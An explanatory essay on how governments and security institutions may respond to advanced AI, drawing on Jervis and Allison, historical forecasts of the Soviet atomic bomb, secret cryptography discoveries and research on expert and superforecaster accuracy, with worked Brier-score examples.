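# How governments and security institutions respond to advanced AI: what each side knows, and how well the responses are forecast

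## Who knows what about advanced AI, and how a forecast of government action is tested

A small number of companies, called frontier developers or AI labs, train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Systems well short of that already matter to governments, because a model that helps programmers find flaws in software also helps attackers break into it. Researchers, officials and former lab employees have therefore tried to predict how governments will respond. Some expect the state to take over the industry, while others expect it to buy from the industry, regulate it lightly or do little.

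People act on these predictions. A company that expects government inspectors will prepare for them, and an official who expects companies to cooperate has little reason to ask Congress for powers to compel them. The accuracy of a prediction depends partly on what the predictor can know, and the relevant knowledge is spread across different groups.

### What developers, security professionals and officials can see

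A developer's own staff work with models that nobody outside has used. They see internal test results, including the bad ones, and know what the company plans to train next. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether the US federal government could detect an AI emergency that began inside such a company. In one of their invented scenarios, a new model speeds up a lab's research tenfold. Some employees think this endangers national security, but they don't know which office to call or whether anyone there would take them seriously. Officials have heard of runaway AI progress but rank it below China and AI-enabled weapons as a concern. The scenario is not evidence of how a real lab would behave. To provide what they thought the government lacked, Wasil and colleagues proposed regular interviews with lab employees, a hotline with trained staff, and auditors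 who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

The security community (the people who work on defense, intelligence, cyber and weapons policy, inside and outside government) studies adversaries. Some of its members read classified reports, and many have watched agencies reach decisions, which few engineers have. Secret knowledge can mislead as well as help. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) cited the view that officials who knew of secret American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union understood some Soviet statements better than officials who did not. He added that the same officials may sometimes have misread statements by wrongly assuming that the Soviet speaker knew of the flights too.

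State institutions can learn about advanced AI by testing it, demanding information about it and buying it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware reported that the center had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model will do when it doesn't refuse, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

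The US government's assessments of AI models before release depend on the companies' consent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies for up to 30 days of government assessment before a release, which Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described as a sharp change of position. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House Accord that six technology companies signed that September is also voluntary (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Its signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), so the companies choose the auditor.

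The US government can also compel companies to cooperate under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private production and demand information for national defense. A department that buys a model can write tests and conditions of use into the contract. Someone still has to understand the results, but the practitioners surveyed for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) agreed that the government lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems.

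An engineer may know precisely what a model can do but not who in Washington would have to sign an order about it, while an official who does know may never have seen the model tested.

### What a government might do

Forecasts of "the government response" cover very different acts.

| Response | What the state does | An event that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Leaves developers to their own plans | A year passes with no new rule, contract or demand |
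| Buying | Pays for models or research | A department signs a contract |
| Regulating | Binds every company of a certain kind | A law imposes reporting or security duties |
| Supervising | Watches development from close by | Inspectors start work inside a lab |
| Coercing | Threatens or orders one company | An agency orders a lab to supply or withhold a model |
| Taking over | Acquires ownership or full control | The state buys out the shareholders or replaces the management |
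| Bargaining with rivals | Negotiates limits or warnings with other states | Two governments sign an agreement on AI |

These responses can overlap. A government can buy from a company while threatening it, and it can bargain with a rival state while doing any of the others.

*Nationalization*, in which the state acquires ownership or full control of a company, belongs in the row for taking over. A state can take control without taking ownership, as the US government did in 2008 when it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their shares. *Soft nationalization* means that the state gains control step by step, through contracts, security rules and oversight, without taking ownership. It ranges from buying through supervising to the edge of coercing. Its lower end is blurry because plenty of industries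 have government contracts and inspectors but aren't considered nationalized. In a *government-led project*, the state decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. This is close to a takeover of the model, but the company that does the work could stay private.

Writers disagree about what "soft" nationalization means, so two people can both predict it and expect different things. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes every version, uses the term for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. A government purchase of a tenth of a lab's shares would clearly count under that definition but not under the one above, because the state would have acquired ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies".

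### From a capability to a decision

To predict a technology, a forecaster can often extend a measured trend, such as the score of the best model on a fixed test, though the trend may break. To predict a state's reaction, the forecaster must also predict several further steps. Somebody has to notice the new capability and report it, the people who read the report have to see it as a problem for them, and someone with legal authority has to want to act and win the argument with colleagues who don't. Suppose a response needs five such steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. Even if the technology arrives as forecast, the chance of the response is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. It could be higher, because governments sometimes have more than one route to the same act.

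Jervis's work concerns how decision-makers interpret the reports they receive. His first hypothesis is that they fit incoming information into the theories they already hold. He drew on laboratory work as well as diplomatic history. In an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people took longer to recognize playing cards with the wrong color for their suit, and at first often mistook them for normal ones. In another experiment, business executives read the same data about a company and recommended what would be best for the whole firm, but their answers reflected the departments they came from. Jervis thought that fitting new information to an existing theory can be rational, because one odd report shouldn't overturn a view that rests on a lot of evidence.

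Jervis expected misunderstanding when the sender and receiver of a message have different concerns and information, especially if each assumes that the other shares his own. In November 1941 Washington told General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short, whose command worried mostly about sabotage, took the warning to mean sabotage. Washington also wrongly believed that Short had seen the decoded Japanese messages that would have made the meaning plain. A lab could make the same mistake when it reports a test result that its own staff find alarming.

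In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis argued that threats go wrong when statesmen do not understand how their counterparts see the world. The foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues makes a similar claim about AI, that what decision-makers believe a model can do matters as much as what it can actually do.

Another of Jervis's hypotheses bears on *warning shots*, harmful or alarming AI incidents that fall short of catastrophe and might prompt a government to act. Jervis thought that people fit contrary evidence into their existing beliefs more easily when it arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each piece. If that is right, ten small incidents spread over a year might move officials less than one incident that carried the same information. This extrapolates from a 1968 research note on how states misread each other, and Jervis warned that psychological findings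 apply to organizations "only with great care".

He also held that people see other actors as more centralized and coordinated than they are. The political scientist Graham Allison turned this kind of observation into a theory of government. His *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) compared foreign policy to a chess game seen on a screen. A viewer naturally assumes that one player with a plan is moving the pieces, but they could belong to several organizations that each move their own set by routine, or to several players with different goals who bargain over every move. In the last case, which is the bureaucratic-politics account, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials who share power and disagree.

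On October 4, 1962, the responsible committee decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, where analysts suspected there were Soviet missiles. The State Department pressed for less risky options such as drones, and the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) disputed whose pilots should fly. Air Force pilots eventually trained on the CIA's aircraft, and the flight succeeded on October 14. Allison presented this episode as an example of organizational routine, though it also involved plenty of bargaining.

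After the missiles were found, President Kennedy was interested in a limited air strike, but the Air Force told him that it could not guarantee success. Its planners had ruled the option out because they classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts looked again and found that moving the missiles took six days. So the president's view of what was possible had come from the specialists' label.

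Allison worked from a single crisis, but he chose one that should have suited the opposite view, because a small group was deciding under extreme threat. Officers at the US National War College have studied his models. The college's course syllabus, *Theories and Models of Decision Making*, sums up one lesson by saying that decision-makers "stand where they sit", meaning that their positions depend on their posts. Later critics have argued that the models need substantial reformulation. A more basic problem for forecasters is that knowing agencies will bargain doesn't tell them which will win, though it does suggest asking which agency a forecast is about. In the US, the Commerce Department tests AI models, the Pentagon buys them, and the White House writes executive orders.

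### Putting a number on it

Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis found little difference in how the two men treated evidence. Each fitted the news to what he already believed. An expert's famous success may therefore reflect good judgment or a fixed opinion that happened to suit the times, and we need to check many of the expert's forecasts to tell which.

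This is why forecasters use probabilities. A forecaster assigns a probability to a stated event, and once the outcome is known, anyone can compute the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

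Squaring rewards honesty. If an event really has probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't affect the last term. The first is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating for effect worsens the score on average.

In this invented example, three people answer four questions about what the US government will do within one calendar year. One is an AI engineer, one is a former defense official, and the third is a clerk who knows little about either field. The clerk has looked up 20 past cases in which a new technology alarmed security officials. The government took a comparably significant step in 5 of them, so the clerk answers every question with 25 percent. The past cases are a *reference class*, a set of similar events whose frequency serves as a starting estimate. Each person's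 squared error is in brackets.

| Question | Engineer | Former official | Clerk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress requires tests before release | 70% (0.49) | 20% (0.04) | 25% (0.06) | No |
| An agency legally blocks a release | 60% (0.16) | 20% (0.64) | 25% (0.56) | Yes |
| The government buys shares in a lab | 30% (0.09) | 10% (0.01) | 25% (0.06) | No |
| The US and China sign limits on training | 20% (0.04) | 30% (0.09) | 25% (0.06) | No |
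| **Brier score** | **0.195** | **0.195** | **0.188** | |

The engineer and the official scored the same, and the clerk scored slightly better than both, although people would remember the engineer as the one who saw the blocked release coming. Four questions are far too few to rank anyone, and the clerk was lucky that exactly one event in four occurred. The clerk's method also depends on a judgment about which technologies to list. Had the list held only weapons technologies, the government might have acted in 6 cases out of 8. Saying 75 percent throughout would have scored 0.44, much worse than a coin flip. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it belongs with weapons or with ordinary software.

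The engineer's 60 percent came from three estimates: a 50 percent chance of a serious AI incident, a 90 percent chance of a blocked release if one occurred, and a 30 percent chance of a blocked release if none did (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6). The 90 and 30 percent figures are *conditional forecasts*, probabilities that one event follows if another does or does not occur. Suppose the year passes without an incident, but an agency blocks a release anyway because it fears that foreign spies will steal the model. The overall forecast still scores a respectable 0.16, but the 30 percent forecast scores 0.49. The 90 percent forecast gets no score because there was no incident. The engineer correctly thought a block was likely, but mostly for the wrong reason, and the overall score doesn't show this. Many predictions about AI policy are also conditional (*if* there is a disaster, *then* the state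 will step in), and most will go unscored unless a disaster occurs.

By contrast, a prediction that "the government will wake up" is hard to test because it gives no date and names no office or action. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), there were reports in early May that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The order came a month later and made review voluntary. Both those who had predicted that the government would wake up and those who had predicted that it wouldn't could claim to be right, since the government had acted but no official had gained the power to stop a release. A more specific prediction, "By June 30, 2026, the president will sign an order that sets up government review of frontier models before release", would have been true. Adding "and that forbids release without approval"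 would have made it false.

Jervis likewise advised statesmen to decide before events occur what evidence would count for and against their theories, so that they would know when to be surprised. For a forecast, this means naming the actor, the action, the deadline and the public record that will settle any dispute.

Soft nationalization doesn't happen on a single day, so a precise forecast has to break it into specific events, such as a requirement of security clearances for lab staff or a government veto over releases. Someone can always object that these events don't capture what matters about soft nationalization. Secrecy is a harder problem. If an agency pressures a company in a classified meeting and the company quietly complies, a forecaster who predicted exactly that will be scored as wrong.

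## Atomic scientists and codebreakers

In 1945 American scientists, soldiers and politicians began to estimate how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Many of them gave a number of years, which we can score against the date of the first Soviet test, August 29, 1949. They also made political predictions, which are harder to score.

### When the Soviet Union would get the bomb

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, made one of the earliest forecasts two months before the bombing of Hiroshima. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the government that after the first demonstration of the weapon, other nations might need "three or four years" to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The scientists thought secrecy would protect the United States for only a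 few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. They also doubted that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, would run short of uranium.

The Soviet test came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The forecast of when others would "draw even" is harder to judge, because it could refer to the weapons' quality or their number. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States, but its arsenal didn't match the American one in size until the late 1970s.

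General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saw more of its secrets than anyone else. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin found three estimates that Groves gave in late 1945 of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he allowed three years for the science and at least five for the industrial work. In October he told the House of Representatives 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate 15 to 20, "more likely the latter".

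Groves drew some of his confidence from the industrialists who had built his plants. One of them, Rafferty, thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant that enriched uranium using special barriers, and five years just to develop the barrier, according to the defense publication War on the Rocks. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which reactors produce, so it didn't require such a plant. In June 1948 Groves was still writing that the Soviets couldn't build a bomb within a decade, even with the complete American blueprints.

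Gordin collected most of the estimates below.

| Date | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb | How far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration | 3 weeks too early, at the long end |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years | About 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years too late |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 2 years | Nearly 2 years too early |
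| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | About 2 years too late |
| October 1946 | CIA | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest | At least 2 years too late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

The CIA's analysts admitted in 1946 that their figures on the Soviet atomic bomb were "educated guesswork" (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). Further work made the estimates more precise but less accurate. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA's director told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable.

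The analysts had ample technical knowledge, and many were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They relied heavily on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had little usable uranium ore. In December 1946 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making extremely pure calcium, which helps separate uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. The analysts recognized that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that Soviet ore reserves couldn't support them. This is a good example of Jervis's first hypothesis, that people fit new reports into the theories they already hold, although here the people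 were scientists and the theory was geological.

The estimates also went to military planners, who wanted to be on the safe side. The State Department's Gordon Arneson explained in a July 1949 cover note that the estimates were therefore based on fairly quick Soviet progress. Even so, the earliest date given was mid-1950. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on August 24, five days before the test. Burr (2009) found in declassified files that they repeated it again on September 20, even though an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the explosion on September 3.

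After Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, the CIA's director told Congress that he had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date in his forecast. Senator Brien McMahon then read out the most probable date, which was almost four years off. A forecaster who gives two dates without a probability for each can later cite whichever was closer.

Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviets would take longer to build a bomb. Groves knew that his purchasing organization controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he knew how much industry a bomb required. The need for uranium and industry did slow the Soviets. But Stalin could take resources from a poor civilian population and remove factories from Eastern Europe, and he had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Groves knew more than anyone about the spying,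 yet he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

The pattern has exceptions. The Chicago scientists had plenty of secret knowledge, and Vandenberg, who had much less, guessed too short a time. The best forecast may also have been partly luck. Burr writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, all else equal, their test would have come in 1950 or 1951, and Bethe and Seitz would have been closer than the Franck committee. Szilard signed the committee's report in June but told Congress in October that the Soviets might need six years, so his later forecast would have been right and his earlier one wrong.

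The forecasters also meant different things by "having a bomb". Some meant a working reactor, some a first test and others a stockpile. Gordin argues that this made their agreement on "five years" look firmer than it was. People who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947.

### How the scientists fared on politics

The Chicago scientists wrote their report mainly to influence a political decision, and they failed. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, had already discussed a demonstration and rejected it. Its members worried that the bomb might not work, or that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area. Stimson took the committee's recommendations to Truman on June 6, according to *The Manhattan Project*,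 a history of the program. The scientists did not finish their report until June 11.

The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, later remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists, who could write to Washington or go there but never got a reaction.

Other scientists with the same technical knowledge gave the opposite advice. The four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power.

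Franck and colleagues misjudged the American public by treating poison gas as a guide to its views on the atomic bomb. Polls had shown that Americans opposed using poison gas even if it would shorten the war, so the scientists doubted that people who understood the bomb would support its first use. They were "certain" that the public would back every attempt to make its use impossible. In August 1945, a Gallup poll found that 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings.

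The Chicago scientists' main political forecast was that an arms race was certain without effective international control, and it held up. They also argued that if agreement looked unlikely, the United States should keep the bomb hidden to delay the race. This advice assumed that other countries would start in earnest only after a demonstration, but Soviet physicists had begun work in the middle of the war. The scientists' claim that a surprise attack on Japan would damage the chances of agreement cannot be scored, because nobody knows what would have happened without one.

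Scientists had more success in Congress. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers help run a new atomic agency and set heavy penalties for leaks. Many younger Manhattan Project scientists organized against it, although Oppenheimer and some other senior physicists supported it at first. The physicist Edward Condon was scientific adviser to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), which McMahon chaired. In August 1946 Truman signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act, which put the program under five civilian commissioners. The scientists had won civilian control, but the law also imposed strict secrecy and stopped the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Because the scientists had lobbied for civilian control, their success is weak evidence of how well they could forecast.

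They had hoped most of all for international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan that drew on a report Oppenheimer had helped write. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, starting with the mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.

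That September a technical committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which included a Soviet member, found no scientific reason to think control was infeasible. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and never took effect.

Franck and colleagues had written that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. But Stalin had decided in 1945 to push for his own bomb, so the desire is doubtful too. Historians still disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan the Americans could have offered. Groves was badly wrong about when the Soviets would get the bomb, but he did see how intrusive any control would have to be. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, he told senators that inspectors would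 have to go "into every man's house".

Officials were not reliably better at politics. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to use the atomic monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. In 1948, while the US still had that monopoly, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Analysts at the CIA office that missed the Soviet bomb maintained that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury thinks later research has vindicated them on that broad question, but they then failed to foresee the Korean War.

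### Secret discoveries in cryptography

The Soviet bomb surprised Americans who were trying to learn about a foreign state. In cryptography, academics spent years working toward ideas that others in their own or allied countries had already discovered and kept secret.

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. With a public-key method, anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key needed to read it.

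James Ellis worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a wartime Bell Telephone report gave him a clue, that the central question came to him in bed one night, and that he proved in a few minutes that non-secret encryption was possible. He had no practical way to do it, but his colleague Cocks (1973) described one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt, but decrypting requires the two primes, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them.

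GCHQ released Ellis's account only in December 1997. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reported that experts believed its claims.

The other secret concerns the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. It involves an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way and compares the results. Some differences in the output appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use these patterns to work out parts of the secret key.

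| Idea | Secret work | Open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | Over 6 years |
| A practical method based on primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | Over 3 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ, August 1976 (he had the idea earlier) | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months or more |
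| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM design team, by 1974 | Sean Murphy, 1990, then Eli Biham and Shamir | About 16 years |

Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, eventually explained the silence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). According to him, the designers had strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, but did not publish their reasons after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The attack worked against many ciphers, and publication would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries.

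IBM was hiding a strength. Outsiders could tell that it was withholding something, and many suspected a weakness that would let anyone who knew of it read the messages. The attack that Biham and Shamir later published is impractical because it needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages encrypted under the target's key. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack his team had known, and he refused to say.

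In 1977 Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented a public-key scheme built on a different mathematical problem. By Ellis's account, nobody in his closed community had anticipated it, though its security turned out to be weak. Ellis also wrote that agencies normally release such work only when they see no further benefit in secrecy, so some leads may still be secret. Agencies also have little reason to publicize the cases in which they were behind. The precedents therefore show that a long secret lead is possible, but not how often it happens.

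### Whether a secret state program could be ahead in AI

Ellis's work stayed secret for almost 28 years, so the absence of public evidence doesn't rule out a similar lead in AI. But Ellis had his idea in one night, and Cocks needed only some number theory to build on it. Training a frontier AI model is closer to running a bomb program, because it takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, as much electricity as a town, and scarce staff who know how to make the training work.

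Nuclear bomb programs leave traces. Western intelligence learned about the Soviet one from calcium shipments, carloads of ore and the letters that German scientists wrote home. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it. A secret AI program would need chips, and a few companies make nearly all of the best ones. Satellites can see large data centers and their power connections. If many leading AI researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, their colleagues would notice.

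These traces make a secret program harder to hide, though not impossible. The Manhattan Project, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses as an analogy for a future government AI effort, kept whole factory towns secret from most Americans. Analysts can also misread what they find, as the CIA did with the calcium. But Groves had no commercial competitors, whereas the head of a secret AI program would have to compete with some of the world's richest companies for the same chips and people, and could tell recruits little about the job.

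Governments also buy AI models from these companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government with a better model of its own would have less reason to buy theirs, but it might still do so, because agencies keep secrets from each other and an office without the right clearances still needs software.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 10 percent chance that a secret program is ahead. They think the government would buy commercial models with 95 percent probability if there were no such program and 60 percent if there were one. After seeing the purchases, they should lower their estimate to

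(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 7 percent.

The purchases are therefore weak evidence against a secret lead. The need for chips, power and staff is a better reason to start with a low probability.

An agency is more likely to have a secret method than a secret frontier model. It might know how to make other people's models misbehave, or how to train its own with fewer chips. If companies needed 100,000 chips for a training run and a secret technique cut the requirement tenfold, an agency could manage with 10,000, which would be much easier to hide. The lead would last only as long as thousands of company researchers failed to find the technique. A handful of academics took about six years to catch up with Ellis and less than four to catch up with Cocks, so I expect most such leads in AI to be short. I am not too sure of this, because differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16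 years.

Gordin observes that the private information in today's AI forecasts is held by companies, whereas it was once held by the military. IBM already had private information of this kind in 1974. Its designers knew something that academics did not, and they kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA. If anyone is secretly ahead in AI today, it is probably the frontier developers, whose staff already use models that the public hasn't seen.

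## How well experts forecast politics

Staff at the frontier developers know the most about advanced AI. Whether to rely on them to predict what governments will do about it depends on how much knowledge of a subject helps people forecast the political events around it. The atomic scientists made too few forecasts to show how much such knowledge helps, but since the 1980s researchers have scored tens of thousands of expert forecasts, most about ordinary politics and a few about AI.

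### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large test of how well experts forecast politics in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He and his colleagues report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the test covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see how the predictions turned out. For each question, experts spread ten points over three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

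Tetlock measured forecasters' calibration and discrimination. A forecaster has good *calibration* if, for example, about 70 percent of the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance happen. She has good *discrimination* if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who looks up how often governments lose elections and repeats that figure every time will be well calibrated but have poor discrimination, because she gives the same probability to governments that go on to lose as to those that go on to win.

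Tetlock also had experts forecast outside their own fields. These "dilettantes", as he called them, did about as well as the specialists. CXO Advisory, in a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, reports that the returns on specific expertise diminish quickly and that everybody overestimated the probability of change. The specialists made this mistake more than the dilettantes. This matters for AI because most of the interesting predictions about governments are predictions of change.

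Forecasts that simply assumed the recent past would continue were more accurate than the experts' forecasts, and formal statistical models beat the experts by much more, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Among the experts, "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and change their minds fairly readily, outperformed "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere. Hedgehogs would include an engineer who explains all of politics by the growth of computing power and an official who explains it all by rivalry with China.

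The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought readers would draw too harsh a lesson from it. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he objected that Tetlock had asked hard questions on which experts disagree and left out easier ones that would have shown their knowledge. Tetlock had also tested Berkeley undergraduates who got only a short briefing, and they did far worse than the experts. So some knowledge helped a lot, though further specialization helped little. A lab employee may resemble one of Tetlock's dilettantes if they follow politics closely, but may be closer to the undergraduates if they don't.

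### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It chose five university and industry teams to find better ways to predict world events, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. It trained some of them in probability, put some in groups, and each year moved the most accurate 2 percent into elite teams of *superforecasters*. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that the project was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than the other four teams.

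In November 2013 the Washington Post's David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. No published data compare the two groups directly, though people have since repeated his report as a settled finding that superforecasters beat the analysts.

Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the program, and his colleagues made the nearest comparison. On 139 questions from the tournament's third year, they compared the project's forecasts with those on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal site where analysts traded on the outcomes of events. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate, enough to lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.13.

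The winning method pooled ordinary volunteers with superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 1, a step known as *extremizing*. A common formula turns a combined probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

With *a* = 2, a combined forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. The rationale is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. If several people arrive at 70 percent for different reasons, their combined reasons justify a higher number.

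In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Yagudin and colleagues at the research consultancy Arb reviewed the available studies and pointed to two other results in Goldstein's data. Volunteers trading on their own market did about as well as the analysts did on theirs, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. At least part of the volunteers' famous advantage over the analysts therefore came from how the project combined its forecasts. Goldstein's team had also picked the best method after seeing the results, although they said several others came within 2 percent of it.

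Some indirect evidence supports Good Judgment. In the tournament's fourth year the superforecasters had their own market, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the method that had beaten the analysts the year before. But this evidence combines two comparisons made in different years on different questions. It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their areas of expertise. A commenter on the Arb review pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the ruble.

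The analysts' main work is writing reports, which are harder to score because they use words such as "likely" more often than figures such as "70 percent". In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had readers translate the language of 41 reports into probabilities, and found that the analysts' prediction market was more accurate than the reports. The psychologist David Mandel questioned this result. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and the readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also drew the most accurate forecasts from the reports, so the comparison may have measured the readers as much as the analysts.

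In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and were able to quantify 2,013 of them. Calibration and discrimination were both very good, and the main fault was underconfidence. The analysts presumably had some choice about what to forecast, which would have improved their results. Still, this is decent evidence that people who study governments for a living can predict what governments will do.

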